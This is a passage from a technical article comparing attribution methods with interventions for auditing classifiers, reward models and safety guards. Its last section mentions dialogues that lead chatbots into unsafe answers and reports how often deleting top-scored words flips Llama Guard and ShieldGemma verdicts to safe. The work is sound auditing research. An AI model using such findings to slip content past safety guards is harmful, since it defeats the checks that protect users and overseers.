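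One classifier wrongly flagged 78 percent of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims. In plainly hateful sentences, replacing the word "Muslims" usually removed the flag (a necessity of 0.91), and the word was usually enough to produce the flag (a sufficiency of 0.74). Yet the word's average LIME score in those sentences was −0.002, while its SHAP score was 0.89.

### How the replacements worked

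The researchers estimated a word's necessity by masking random groups of words that included it, having a language model fill the gaps, and counting how often the verdict changed. They estimated its sufficiency by keeping the word, replacing other words, and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. Each word got about 100 replacements on average.

To fill the gaps, they used a version of GPT-2 further trained only on harmless text. Without that training, it might have completed a sentence about Muslims with an insult, which the classifier would have been right to flag.

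The researchers used three datasets and trained two classifiers on each, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general. The table shows the results for "Muslims" and identifies each dataset by its first author.

| Training data and label | Harmless sentences flagged | SHAP | LIME | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 78% | 0.84 | 0.013 | 0.81 |
| Founta, abuse | 78% | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.82 |
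| Davidson, hate | 78% | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| Davidson, abuse | 22% | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.41 |
| Vidgen, hate | 82% | 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.88 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 96% | 0.75 | 0.087 | 0.88 |

SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), even though the Founta classifier flagged more than three times as many harmless sentences. The word's sufficiency scores did reflect this difference, at 0.82 for Founta and 0.41 for Davidson.

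These are the worst cases for SHAP. The researchers also tested "women", which makes twelve combinations of classifier and word. Across all twelve, the published figures give a rank correlation with the false alarm rate of 0.98 for sufficiency, 0.79 for SHAP and 0.60 for LIME. SHAP was a fairly good guide overall, though this is based on only twelve results from six classifiers.

LIME's result may reflect its settings as much as the method. The researchers used the default settings, and all twelve average scores were between −0.032 and 0.087, even for classifiers that plainly depended on these words.

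The comparison also gives sufficiency an advantage. SHAP explains the score of a hateful sentence, where "Muslims" shares the attribution with words like "disgust". Sufficiency measures how the classifier responds when harmless text surrounds the word, which is almost the same as testing it on harmless sentences, so it's not surprising that sufficiency predicts the results of that test.

The researchers describe the quality of the replacements as mixed and say it tended to fall as the number of gaps rose. One replacement for a sentence calling a group "the dumbest people" was "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people", which changes the group and negates the insult. But the false alarm rates come from sentences that people wrote for a test suite, so they don't depend on these replacements.

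### One word is enough for a disagreement

An attribution and an intervention can disagree even when neither contains an error. Suppose a guard represents each word as a single number e, which is 1 for "kill", 0.8 for "stop" and 0 for the baseline. The prompt contains one word, and the guard flags any score above 0.5. The table compares two such guards.

| Guard | Score at 0 (baseline) | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.8 ("stop") | Score at 1 ("kill") | Integrated gradients for "kill" |
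|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped: min(1, 2e) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V-shaped: \|2e − 1\| | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Because there is only one word, completeness means its attribution must equal the score for "kill" minus the score for the baseline. For the capped guard, the attribution is 1, the highest possible, but replacing "kill" with "stop" changes nothing. For the V-shaped guard, the attribution is 0, but replacing "kill" with a word at 0.5 would lower the score from 1 to 0 and remove the verdict.

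Both attributions correctly describe how the score for "kill" differs from the score for an empty input. But the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that they don't necessarily help an auditor predict how the score changes when another word replaces "kill".

The result of a substitution also depends on the replacement word. An auditor who tried only "stop" would conclude that the capped guard doesn't depend on "kill", although replacing "kill" with a word at 0.1 would lower the score to 0.2. With the V-shaped guard, "stop" lowers the score to 0.6 without changing the verdict.

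### Contributions and effects in reward models

Researchers published several larger comparisons in 2026, mostly on systems that aren't guards. *reward-lens* examined two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, with about 8 billion parameters each. A reward model gives each of a chatbot's answers a single numerical score, much like a guard's verdict score, and developers use these scores to train the chatbot.

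This makes a simple kind of attribution possible. A transformer builds its final vector by adding up the outputs of its parts, and Skywork turns that vector h into a score r with a list of weights w:

$$r = w \cdot h + b, \qquad h = h_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{c=1}^{64} h_c$$

Each of the 32 layers has two of the 64 parts, one made up of its attention heads and the other of its neurons. The attribution of part c is w · h_c. These attributions, the embedding's share and the constant b add up exactly to the score.

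The experiment then patched each part's activations from a rejected answer into the run on a preferred one and measured how much the score changed. If parts with large attributions also had large effects, ranking the parts by attribution and by effect would give similar orders. The table shows the rank correlations between the absolute values of the attributions and effects.

| Quality on which the answers differed | Skywork | ArmoRM |
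|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness example, the three largest contributions came from the neurons of the last three layers, but patching those neurons had almost no effect. Patching the first two layers had the largest effects, although their contributions were unremarkable.

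The paper attributes this to redundancy, because other parts can make up for a late part but not for an early one. A simpler reason probably also matters. The attribution counts only what a part adds directly to the final vector, whereas the first layer affects the score mostly through the 31 layers after it. Patching includes these indirect effects, so the two methods would differ even in a network without redundancy.

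Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the individual values are unreliable. Still, the experiment gives a clear reason not to treat a part's direct contribution as its importance. This also applies to a guard, whose log-odds can be divided among its layers in much the same way.

### Attribution patching

Patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes per pair of answers on one processor, while computing the contributions took about 10 seconds. To save time, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from one gradient computation. If a is a part's activation, δ is the change that the patch would make, and M is the model's score, the true effect and the estimate are

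$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The estimate is exact if the score changes in a straight line as the activation moves from a to a + δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied what goes wrong when it doesn't. They write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

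where H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The first term takes only one more backward pass to compute, so they add it to the estimate as a correction. For example, if M(a) = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2. The correction is half of the second derivative, which is 1, and the corrected estimate is exactly 3.

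They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, which is 0.5 in this example. A score near or above 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

Some earlier fixes used only the curvature of the patched part's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that this had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature that matters, because most of the error arises in later layers. Correcting the estimates with it made them far worse than leaving them alone.

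They tested their correction on general language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five most important parts, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows the error when the patch is divided into five small steps and each step is corrected. In the names task, the model must work out which of two people receives something.

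| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On the names task, five steps nearly eliminated the error for GPT-2 and Llama. A single correction overshot and doubled the error for Pythia, where the patches were unusually large. Neither version helped much on Gemma's factual questions.

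Attribution patching can miss an important part of a model. In one GPT-2 example, it underestimated an attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly marked the estimate as doubtful, and correcting the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

But the reliability score raises many false alarms. On Pythia, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the parts whose relative error was above one half, but only 36 percent of the parts it flagged had such an error. That seems acceptable if the auditor uses the score to decide which parts to patch properly.

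A single correction can't fix the estimate for the capped guard. Moving e from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 1, but the gradient and second derivative are both zero at e = 1, so the corrected estimate is still 0. Estimating the change in five steps gives −0.8, because the last two steps start below e = 0.5, where the score is no longer flat.

### Features learned from activations

Researchers also divide activations into "features" and study which ones matter. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Ideally each direction stands for something recognizable, such as praise or a mention of Turkey.

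Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions find the features that affect sentiment in GPT-2. They trained probes to recognize positive movie reviews from the features, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient-times-input to explain the probes. Then they steered GPT-2 along each of 116 features and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful".

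For the nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods correlated moderately to strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80). But SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the steering effects, and none of the three reliably predicted whether a feature pushed toward "wonderful" or "awful". So an auditor who gets similar rankings from two attribution methods shouldn't count the second as confirmation of the first.

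The SHAP attributions explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP was wrong about the probe. The probe could rely heavily on a feature that has little effect on GPT-2's output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested 100 pairs of sentences, made by adding a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting a sentiment word. SHAP identified the features changed by additions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but was close to chance for deletions, at 0.52. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect.

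*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains more precisely how a feature can predict an output without affecting it. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output copies only the second. A probe trained on the first predicts the output perfectly. It would also predict a rise of 1 in the output if the first activation rose by 1, but changing only that activation leaves the output unchanged.

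They compared the changes predicted from a probe with the effects of real ablations in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. The probe-based prediction had the right sign in 17 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model. A gradient-based prediction designed for that particular ablation had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent.

The probe did worse than chance partly because the researchers counted predictions of zero as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted zero effect for features active only at earlier tokens. A probe that reads only a guard's last token could miss a single word's influence for the same reason.

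### Matching the attribution to the intervention

The success of those gradient-based predictions suggests that attributions do much better when they describe the same change as the intervention makes. The clearest test of this is in *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which used ten trained versions of a model of fruit fly vision. The model detects motion, and its wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. It is small enough to intervene on all 604 of its connection types, one at a time.

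In the main experiment, Dhawan replaced the signal through each connection with its average over other movies and measured the effect on two responses to motion. When Dhawan used attribution patching to estimate the effect of setting each connection to zero, the estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.126 with the measured effects. When he used it to estimate the effect of the replacement made in the experiment, the correlation rose to 0.872.

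Finding the most important connections depended less on this match. The mismatched version included 49 percent of the 20 most important connections in its own top 20, and the matched version included 66 percent in its top 20. A mismatched attribution may therefore still help an auditor choose what to test, even if its effect estimates are badly wrong.

Integrated gradients can also match the effect of a substitution if the baseline is the replacement word. With "stop" as the baseline, it attributes 0 to "kill" in the capped guard and 0.4 in the V-shaped one, exactly the effects of replacing "kill" with "stop". This works for longer prompts too if the baseline is the same prompt with one word replaced, since that word then gets the whole difference in score. But running the guard on both prompts gives the same number with far less computation. Matching is only worthwhile when one gradient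 computation can replace many interventions, as in attribution patching.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) found moderate agreement with a matched baseline. The researchers asked two reasoning models to judge people's accounts of moral conflicts, with or without a hint from the user that the account's author was in the wrong. They then trained a small network to add a vector to the activations at each token, so that the model would respond as if the user had added or removed the hint.

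Integrated gradients, using a baseline with no added vectors, assigned each vector a score. Removing one vector at a time measured its actual effect. Within a text, the median rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Ranking the vectors by size instead gave 0.36 and 0.53.

These correlations cover only ten vectors per text, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. Including both groups probably makes the correlations higher than they would be among vectors with similar scores. The experiment also removed changes to activations rather than removing words, so it doesn't show how well integrated gradients predict the effect of editing a prompt.

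Even a matched gradient works only for small enough changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by about as much as a feature's highest observed activation, their predictions remained useful. At five times that amount, most predictions were off by more than half their own size.

### When the intervention is the problem

An intervention can disagree with an attribution because the intervention is flawed. Dhawan also tried replacing a connection's signal with the signal's average over the network's input movie. This was supposed to remove the information in the signal, but the average differs between movies with rightward and leftward motion, so some of the information remained.

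Dhawan searched for small groups of connections that could reproduce the network's behavior after replacing all the others in this way, and found one in 16 of 20 searches, with a median size of 4.5 connections. But only three of the groups contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output, so the other 13 couldn't have been processing the model's visual input. When Dhawan set the other connections to zero instead, no group of up to 60 connections reproduced the behavior.

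An auditor who replaces a neuron's activations with their average over the words of the same prompt could wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't matter to a safety classifier. If the neuron responds only to "kill", its average is above zero in prompts that contain "kill" and zero in the rest, so the classifier could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Using an average over other prompts avoids this mistake.

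The patches in the reward models may instead have changed too much. Patching the neurons of Skywork's first layer changed the helpfulness score by 30.3, although the scores of preferred and rejected answers differed by only 6.4 on average. A patch that only transferred the difference between two answers shouldn't normally have several times the effect of replacing the whole answer. The two answers can differ in length and wording, so patching may have given later layers the activations for one word at another word's position. Some of the negative correlations could come from this mismatch rather than from errors in the attributions.

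### Training attribution on counterfactual edits

If interventions are the better evidence, one option is to train a network to predict their results. Subramanian and colleagues did this with their dialogues that lead a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They replaced passages with neutral text and trained the network on the results. A passage counted as strong evidence if replacing it lowered the unsafe score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by at least 0.40. Passages that made little difference when replaced served as negative examples.

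The researchers trained a network on these labels to score every word and message from the user. Its AUROC for finding the passages character by character was 0.94, compared with 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.52 for gradient-times-input, both close to chance. The researchers note that gradients measure the effect of small changes, while replacing a passage is a large change, so the two measurements can differ when the effect levels off or is spread over many words.

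They also tested the network with two real guards, on a separate collection of dialogues called Geometry. From each dialogue a guard had flagged, they deleted the 15 percent of the user's words with the highest scores. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words, or words chosen with a list of risky terms. The table shows how often the verdict changed to safe.

| Guard | Dialogues flagged | Network's top words | Random words | Risky words |
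|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 926 | 50.6% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 1,029 | 28.7% | 15.2% | 7.0% |

The network clearly found text that matters to both guards. The low figures for risky words don't establish that the guards hardly depend on alarming vocabulary. When a dialogue had too few words on the list, the procedure added other words to reach the required number, starting from the beginning of the dialogue, where these conversations tend to be harmless.

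Choosing the right messages seems to matter more than choosing the right words. The researchers also used the trained network itself as the classifier on 182 unsafe test dialogues. Deleting its top words changed its verdict from unsafe to safe in 48.4 percent of them, compared with 44.0 percent for equally long stretches deleted at random positions in the same messages. The network highlighted evidence in 42 percent of a set of deliberately difficult harmless dialogues, so a highlight doesn't mean that anything unsafe is present.

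For an audit of keyword dependence, the more basic limitation is that the training labels record what influenced a chatbot's answers, rather than a guard's verdicts. The network gives a dialogue the same scores whether Llama Guard or ShieldGemma will judge it, so it can't show whether one of them overreacts to "kill". An auditor could adapt the method by replacing words in many prompts, recording how one guard's verdict score changes, and training the network on those changes. The network could then suggest which words to test in new prompts, and checking each suggestion would take only a few runs of the guard.
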